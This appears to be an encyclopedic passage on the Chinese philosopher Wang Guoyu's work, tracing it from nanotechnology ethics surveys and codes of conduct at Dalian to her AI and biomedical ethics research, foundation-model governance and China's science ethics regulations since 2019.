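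Two members of the survey team later put similar questions to Chinese nanotechnology researchers. In results published in 2019, the researchers saw greater benefits than the public did but about the same overall risk. Of 23 applications, they rated food containing nanomaterials the riskiest and displays the least risky. If public support falls, food is therefore a likely place for the decline to start. The later study did not measure whether support had already changed.

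It is uncertain how far the 2013 figures apply outside Dalian. The city is a prosperous port with a large technical university, and its residents do not represent farmers or people in poorer inland provinces. The high awareness was probably not a chance result, because a 2008 Dalian University of Technology survey of 1,000 people had also found that more people knew of nanotechnology in China than in the United States.

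### An edited volume and its foreign codes

In 2015 Science Press published *Respectful and Prudent of the Small: Research on Safety and Ethical Issues of Nanotechnology*, which Wang edited with the nanotoxicologist Zhao Yuliang. The title echoes a Chinese idiom about taking care over small things. The book has 24 chapters in three equal parts: safety, philosophy and ethics, and governance. The safety part covers subjects such as the effects of particles on the lungs. The governance part includes a study of public opinion in Dalian, a comparison of European and American codes of conduct, and a chapter on the role of non-governmental organisations.

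The cooperation between toxicologists and philosophers had begun several years earlier. Liu and Chen's article and Wang's 2011 review of nanoethics appeared in the same special issue of *Chinese Science Bulletin*, and the book has chapters with the same titles. Both articles and the laboratory survey acknowledge the same grant from the state's basic-research programme. Liu and Chen also held that philosophers and social scientists shared the duty to explain the safe use of nanotechnology to the public, which is close to the mediating role Wang claimed for them. The book still largely separates the two groups' work, with the toxicology in one part and the ethics in another.

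The appendix consists of seven foreign documents. They include codes from the German chemical company BASF and from Europe's producers of carbon nanotubes, a workplace guide from the German Chemical Society, and a short guide to the ethical duties of researchers in a network of American laboratories. The most ambitious is the European Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009), which the Commission had adopted as a recommendation to member states in 2008.

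The EU code has seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. "Meaning" requires research to be understandable to the public and to serve people's well-being. The European Commission asks researchers to take safety measures suited to the material, to wait for peer review before publicising results widely, and to publish validated findings on biological effects even when they are negative or null. It encourages them to consider the future uses of their work with other stakeholders at the earliest stage. Funding bodies should demand a risk assessment with every proposal.

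Some clauses are very strict. Under one, researchers should avoid work that deliberately puts nano-objects into the human body, food, toys or cosmetics until studies of long-term safety are available. Read literally, this would stop much of nanomedicine before anyone could test it. Another makes researchers accountable for the effects of their work on future generations, with no explanation of how anyone could hold them to account.

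The code is also voluntary. Ruggiu (2014), in *Responsibilisation phenomena*, calls it "soft regulation" meant to encourage scientists and institutions to regulate themselves. It had little success at first. Dalton-Brown cites a 2011 European project which found that only a small circle of experts knew the code and that it played no part in most researchers' daily work. People consulted by the project complained that the code lacked enforcement, and some suggested making public funding depend on compliance.

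### Who used the term "responsible innovation"?

Much of Wang's work in these years fits the idea of responsible innovation, but she did not organise it around the term. The laboratory survey is about "safety culture" and the "sustainable development" of nanotechnology, and applies the word "responsible" to product development only when describing DuPont's aims. The third part of the edited volume is about "good governance", and the word "responsible" appears there mainly in the titles of foreign codes.

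Wang's Dalian colleagues adopted the term "responsible innovation" more openly. The conference that Yu Xue reported on in 2013 brought together Dutch and Chinese technical universities, and according to Li Runhu, such meetings were held yearly from 2012. Dalian University of Technology's publication list for Yan Ping includes a 2015 article on responsible innovation at the port of Dalian and a 2021 interview with the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven on responsible innovation and the ethics of AI. Dutch contacts were therefore important to the term's use at Dalian, while Wang's own approach owed more to Germany. "Responsible innovation" reasonably describes the aims of her nanotechnology work, but the label comes mostly from the people around her and from later readers.

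### Chinese and European practice

China and the EU had much the same worries about toxic particles and the same economic reasons to develop nanotechnology. Dalton-Brown finds that they differed more in how they dealt with public concern. The Netherlands spent 15% of one nanotechnology programme's budget on research into social effects, and Germany brought trade unions, churches and consumer groups into a national dialogue. Chinese non-governmental organisations were small and had no channel for influencing policy.

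China's main experiment with public participation was a 2008 conference in Beijing on genetically modified food, with 20 members of the public and five experts. Some participants became less deferential to the experts but still supported the government. According to Dalton-Brown, the scientific community saw the experience as negative and turned to a code of conduct to promote acceptance. A code with that purpose could improve scientists' behaviour, but it gives the public no say in what scientists study. It also relies on the responsibility of individual scientists, which Dalton-Brown thought could not guide technological development by itself.

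The two sides were closer on technical rules. China had published 15 nanotechnology standards since 2005, most of them concerned with the risks of particles, and in 2009 it revised its rules on chemicals along lines similar to the EU's. Dalton-Brown thought that the two regions were converging and expected a Chinese code of conduct in 2012, which was too optimistic about the pace. In 2020 Li Runhu wrote that China still had no preventive or compensatory measures for the risks of nanotechnology, and no guidance that could really regulate its development. The first claim is too sweeping, given the existing standards, but it suggests that the specific regulations Wang's team had requested were still missing.

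There is no good evidence that the Dalian surveys changed the rules in any laboratory. Li Runhu cites the laboratory survey, but only to repeat that testing methods are inadequate and safety awareness matters. Nobody appears to have returned to the same workplaces to check whether more of them had acquired an exposure manual. The surveys may have been more useful for their method. Wang Shuo argues that purely normative research has struggled to guide the governance of science, and asks for more questionnaires and case studies, which Wang Guoyu's group was already carrying out in 2011. The clearest change in practice followed the paint-factory deaths. Dalton-Brown reports that Chinese policymakers then paid more attention to managing risk, and in 2011 a large programme began to monitor workers' exposure in factories.

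## From converging technologies to AI ethics, 2016–2026

Wang moved from nanotechnology towards artificial intelligence through her work on converging technologies, the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. She published a paper on them with Ma in 2016, the year she took up her chair at Fudan. She had already argued in 2011 that such combinations make the results of nanotechnology harder to foresee.

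A brain–computer interface illustrates the difficulty. Engineers make tiny electrodes, surgeons place them in the brain, and software turns the signals into commands. If a cursor moves in a way the patient did not intend, the fault could lie with any of them, and it may be unclear whether the patient acted at all. Wang kept working on these devices, and Fudan University lists a 2024 article she wrote with Yang on implants and personal identity. Nordmann's objection to remote possibilities applies less to this work than to the brain scanning in the 2011 review, because surgeons had already put such implants into patients.

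### Posts and projects at Fudan

Much of Wang's work at Fudan has concerned medicine. She became director of its Center for Biomedical Ethics in November 2016. From 2017 to 2020 she worked on a national project on the ethics, policy and regulation of precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances. Fudan University's *Dean* describes her as the project's chief scientist. Over the same years she also had projects on big data ethics and China's research ethics.

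Since November 2022 she has directed the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, which Fudan set up with the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies. She also edits the institute's journal, *Technoethics Inquiry*.

Wang continued to make the argument from uncertainty. In late 2018 she published a short essay whose title calls for an "ethics of uncertainty" in an age of uncertainty and doesn't mention any particular technology.

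### From the digital world to general AI models

In 2021 Wang and the computer scientist Mei Hong wrote about the "ethical order" of the digital world. They identified three existing approaches: criticising the belief that data can explain everything, building ethics into algorithms and devices, and steering innovation through law and policy. They called the third approach responsible innovation, a term Wang had previously left mostly to her colleagues at Dalian, and cited two of its standard European texts. They mainly recommended putting as much effort into improving people's digital skills as China puts into digital infrastructure.

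The clearest link to the Dalian work is *Ethics and governance of general models* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022). General models, which many authors call foundation models, are large models that a developer trains on a great deal of data and others adapt to many tasks. The article describes them as an enabling technology, the term Wang Guoyu had applied to nanotechnology. It also cites a 2005 article by Hubig and Wang on technology assessment to support the point that the choice of data, criteria and definitions affects the result.

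Teng and colleagues start from "emergence", meaning that a model's abilities appear during training without anyone having designed them. In 2011 the uncertainty was about which nanotechnology products would exist, whereas the makers of a general model do not know everything it can do even after they have built it. This makes the Collingridge dilemma harder, because waiting until the technology has taken shape no longer guarantees the missing knowledge.

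A second property is "homogenisation". Developers use similar designs in many fields and build many applications on the same model, so one flaw can affect them all. Teng and colleagues give examples of such flaws. An OpenAI vision model was 99.7% confident that a green apple with an "iPod" label stuck on it was an iPod. When OpenAI tested another model on 10,000 photographs of faces, it was more likely to label men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. These cases show how models can fail, but are weak evidence of how often today's models do.

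The article also returns to fairness within and between generations, which the 2011 review discussed. Teng and colleagues think the energy use of large models could be unfair in both ways, because rich countries get most of the benefit, poor countries suffer most from a warmer climate, and later generations inherit the damage.

Teng and colleagues' most original section uses the American philosopher Don Ihde's account of how technology comes between people and the world. A person looks through glasses but reads a dashboard, and has to trust that the dashboard represents the engine correctly. A general model resembles both, because it extends what people can do and also gives them a picture of the world. Teng and colleagues call this picture a mirror of the training data, not of the world. If the data associate a group of people with crime, so will the model. The Dalian work has nothing comparable,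 because a coating may harm its users but does not give them a picture of the world.

Teng and colleagues find existing remedies too piecemeal. Their best example is Perspective API, a tool that developers used to filter toxic text. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, it scores 0.6. The score measures agreement rather than severity, so a mild insult that every rater flags can score higher than a threat that only six flag. They also object to model providers being the only ones who can review how customers use their models. They recommend interdisciplinary ethics committees, outside review, and ethical work from early in development onward.

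This is the Dalian argument for early assessment applied to a new technology. Two of the three authors worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which helped fund the article and had built one of the models it praises. As with the nanotechnology programmes that paid for ethics research, the funding does not refute the argument, but it gives the authors little reason to ask whether anyone should build such models at all.

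Wang returned to the subject in December 2024 in an article with two co-authors on identifying and governing the risks of foundation models. It takes an ESG perspective, based on the environmental, social and governance criteria that investors apply to companies. It therefore assesses risk at the level of the company, which fits Hubig's emphasis on institutions.

### Can a language model grow morally?

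In *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025), Wang's most philosophical work on AI, Wang and colleagues ask whether training can give a language model something like moral development. They examine reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer.

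Their framework comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who described moral development in terms of impulse, habit and character. A child who grabs a toy acts on impulse. Praise and correction turn sharing into a habit. In Dewey's account, character forms when habits work together, so that a person acts steadily even in situations they have not been trained for.

Wang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI's GPT series on a case about beating someone, examining basic moral knowledge, judgement in dilemmas, and behaviour. Newer models did much better than older ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to learning from experience with human support, which resembles habit formation. They conclude that the models did not reach the stage of character, possibly because the models lack self-consciousness. Human feedback therefore cannot fully align a model with human values, and society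 also needs outside governance and law.

The test results no longer describe what current models can do, since several generations have followed the ones tested. The claim about training has held up better. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), standard training rewards answers that invoke rights and universal principles, so models learn to sound principled whether or not those principles guide their reasoning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Endogeneity in Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Moral Development*, likewise describe models that know a lot about morality but make weak and inconsistent judgments.

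Neither finding shows that character is out of reach. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports a 2025 experiment by An and Du in which reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning improved performance on cases unlike those in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues treat the lack of an inner moral mechanism as an engineering problem and propose a six-layer design to address it. The limit that Wang and colleagues found may therefore be specific to one training method.

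Their appeal to self-consciousness does not depend on which generation of model was tested, but their experiment did not test it. If character means behaving consistently in unfamiliar situations, researchers can measure it without first deciding whether a model is conscious. If it means more than that, better scores could never establish it, and the GPT tests were irrelevant. The case for outside regulation holds either way, since people of good character are also subject to laws.

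Wang has also edited *AI Ethics – A Cross-Cultural Dialogue* with Nordmann and the American philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham. Fudan University lists it as in press with Springer for 2026.

### Governance and ethics committees

Wang also tried to clarify the term "ethics governance", distinguishing three meanings in *Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* (Wang, 2023). If a hospital wants to train a diagnostic model on patients' records, for example, the first level is the authorities dealing with a violation, such as using the records without consent. At the second level, ethics provides the rules, and a committee checks for consent before the project begins. The third level concerns the governing itself, that is, whether the committee acts responsibly, serves human well-being and can justify its decisions.

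The third level goes beyond the 2011 review, which barely addressed who would judge those who govern. It also partly answers Gräb-Schmidt's complaint that procedures need a moral basis, although "human well-being" leaves most of the hard disagreements unresolved.

Wang (2024) draws on her experience of leading and serving on ethics committees to explain why ethics review promotes responsible innovation, in *Ethics committees promote responsible research in China*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. A committee can make ethics part of research before harm occurs, as she had wanted at Dalian. But it normally reviews one project at a time, after somebody has chosen the goal and written the proposal. Constructive and real-time assessment were supposed to influence the goal as well.

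The idea of shared responsibility carried over easily into the later work. Wang used the phrase in the title of a 2023 article on precision medicine, and Teng and colleagues divide duties among developers, users, committees and outside reviewers. Public participation carried over less well. Teng and colleagues include the public among those who supervise AI, but their detailed proposals are for experts and institutions. Wang and Mei want people to take part in digital governance, though mainly by becoming more skilled. Training alone may change less than they hope, because knowledge mattered less than trust in the Dalian survey.

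### The Chinese rules since 2019

In 2019 a Chinese government expert committee issued principles for AI, subtitled "Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence". A national science and technology ethics committee followed. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* dates it to 2019 and *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* to 2020. The ethics committee has subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI.

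Article 103 of a revised law on scientific and technological progress then gave research institutes, universities and companies the main responsibility for the ethics of their own research and required them to have a system for reviewing it (Science and Technology Daily, 2022).

In March 2022 the central offices of China's Communist Party and government issued opinions on strengthening science and technology ethics governance (科技伦理治理), meaning the rules, committees and reviews that apply ethics to research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The opinions require "ethics first", which means preventing problems at the source and applying ethics throughout research and development "so as to achieve responsible innovation". They also require "agile governance", under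 which officials watch for risks and adjust the rules as technology changes. Both requirements closely resemble what Wang had recommended for nanotechnology.

In autumn 2023, the science ministry and other departments issued trial measures for ethics review. An organisation working in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches sensitive areas. For a short list of riskier projects, outside experts must also re-examine the committee's decision. The list includes algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health.

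In August 2025 the industry ministry then published draft measures for AI alone, for public comment. They covered the review of AI projects and support for the organisations carrying out the reviews. In October 2025 the Party's proposals for the next five-year plan listed law, ethics, integrity and safety as separate tasks in science and technology. According to Wang Shuo, a doctoral student at Tsinghua, no earlier document at that level had separated them.

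### How much of this came from Wang?

Wang's official roles in this system are mostly on the medical side. She belongs to the national committee's medical subcommittee but not, according to her faculty page, to the one for AI. The medical and life-science subcommittees have jointly issued guidelines on human–animal chimeras, genome editing and organoids, which are small tissues grown to resemble organs. In AI, she sits on Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics and governance, has advised the city's national AI pilot zone, and co-chairs the ethics committee of the China Computer Federation.

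She also chairs the national steering committee for professional master's degrees in applied ethics. Graduates of these programs could staff the new committees, so this role may give her more lasting influence than any one rule.

Her closest documented link to national policy before 2022 is probably an "emergency project" on the governance of research ethics and integrity, which the National Natural Science Foundation funded from 2018 to 2020. Neither of her Fudan profiles lists a role in drafting the 2022 opinions, the 2023 measures or the AI measures. The similarity between her ideas and the rules is therefore weak evidence that she influenced them, especially since the same ideas have better-documented sources.

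The most important case was in 2018, when the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited as embryos. His project had used forged ethics-review documents, which showed the government that its review system was inadequate. In *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace the "ethics first" policy to this case and describe it as a move from reacting to harm towards preventing it. In May 2019 four Chinese ethicists, not including Wang, called in *Nature* for clearer rules and closer supervision, according to China Services Info's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*.

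Scientists also pressed for change. Zhang, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel (2023), in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, argue that China's life scientists have become better at shaping research policy over two decades. But in a 2020 panel discussion, *Research ethics*, the bioethicist Qiu Renzong recalled policymakers who thought it was too early to discuss ethics, and another participant, Duan, said that some scientists and officials still saw looser standards as a competitive advantage. A scandal probably weakened that view more than any argument about uncertainty could.

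AI ethics also had other models. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China*, Liu, Yang and Gao (2021) proposed extending oversight in stages as the technology advanced, with several levels of ethics bodies and public discussion of safety. Foreign principles also mattered. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* records a forum with the ethics committee of China's AI association on how to apply the widely accepted principles of privacy, safety and transparency. The 2022 opinions also aim for a system that suits national conditions and is "aligned with international trends".

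Wang was one of many people making similar arguments. Liu lists value alignment, responsible innovation and the moral status of AI among the main topics of Chinese philosophy of technology since 2015. Wang's most plausible direct influence is on medical guidelines, Shanghai's AI policy and teaching.

### The criticism of the field

Wang Shuo argues that "science and technology ethics" has grown as a field without agreeing on what it studies. He counted 7,103 articles on the subject in leading Chinese journals up to 2024, with almost one and a half times as many from 2019 onwards, after the gene-editing case, as in all the earlier years. Some writers use the term to mean honesty in research, others the risks of a technology, and others the whole relation between technology and society. His own count reflects this disagreement, since its search terms range from research integrity to medical,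 engineering and AI ethics.

He also doubts that so much writing helps the people who have to govern technology. Organisations around the world issued more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, and in his view they repeated principles while practical measures lagged behind. He recommends simulations and social media analysis as well as surveys and case studies. Such work could correct the assumption that the public is always more cautious than scientists. He cites a finding that, although officials and scientists condemned He Jiankui, some members of the public thought it mattered more for China to be first than to follow international ethical standards.

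Wang Shuo's remedy for the vagueness is less convincing. He proposes a layered framework with precise terms for each layer, but bases it on the question of how "we", including technology and nature as well as people, can live together. This question is broader than most of the definitions he criticises. His opposition to a separate discipline of science and technology ethics is more convincing. An earlier Chinese attempt to turn the study of science and technology into an independent discipline failed, partly because its scope was unclear.

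Wang Guoyu's 2023 paper had already partly answered the complaint about concepts by separating three meanings of ethics governance. Wang Shuo cites it, but for the point that ethical questions about technology call for continuing negotiation and justification. Her record on evidence is better than that of the field he describes. After the Dalian surveys, she co-authored a study of what people in Chinese cities know and think about genetic testing, and in 2026 another on using virtual reality to teach ethics through thought experiments. However, her main empirical work on AI tested language models rather than studying the people who build or regulate them. A survey of which rules AI laboratories have and who follows them, like the one her team began in nanotechnology laboratories in 2011, would answer Wang Shuo's criticism more directly.
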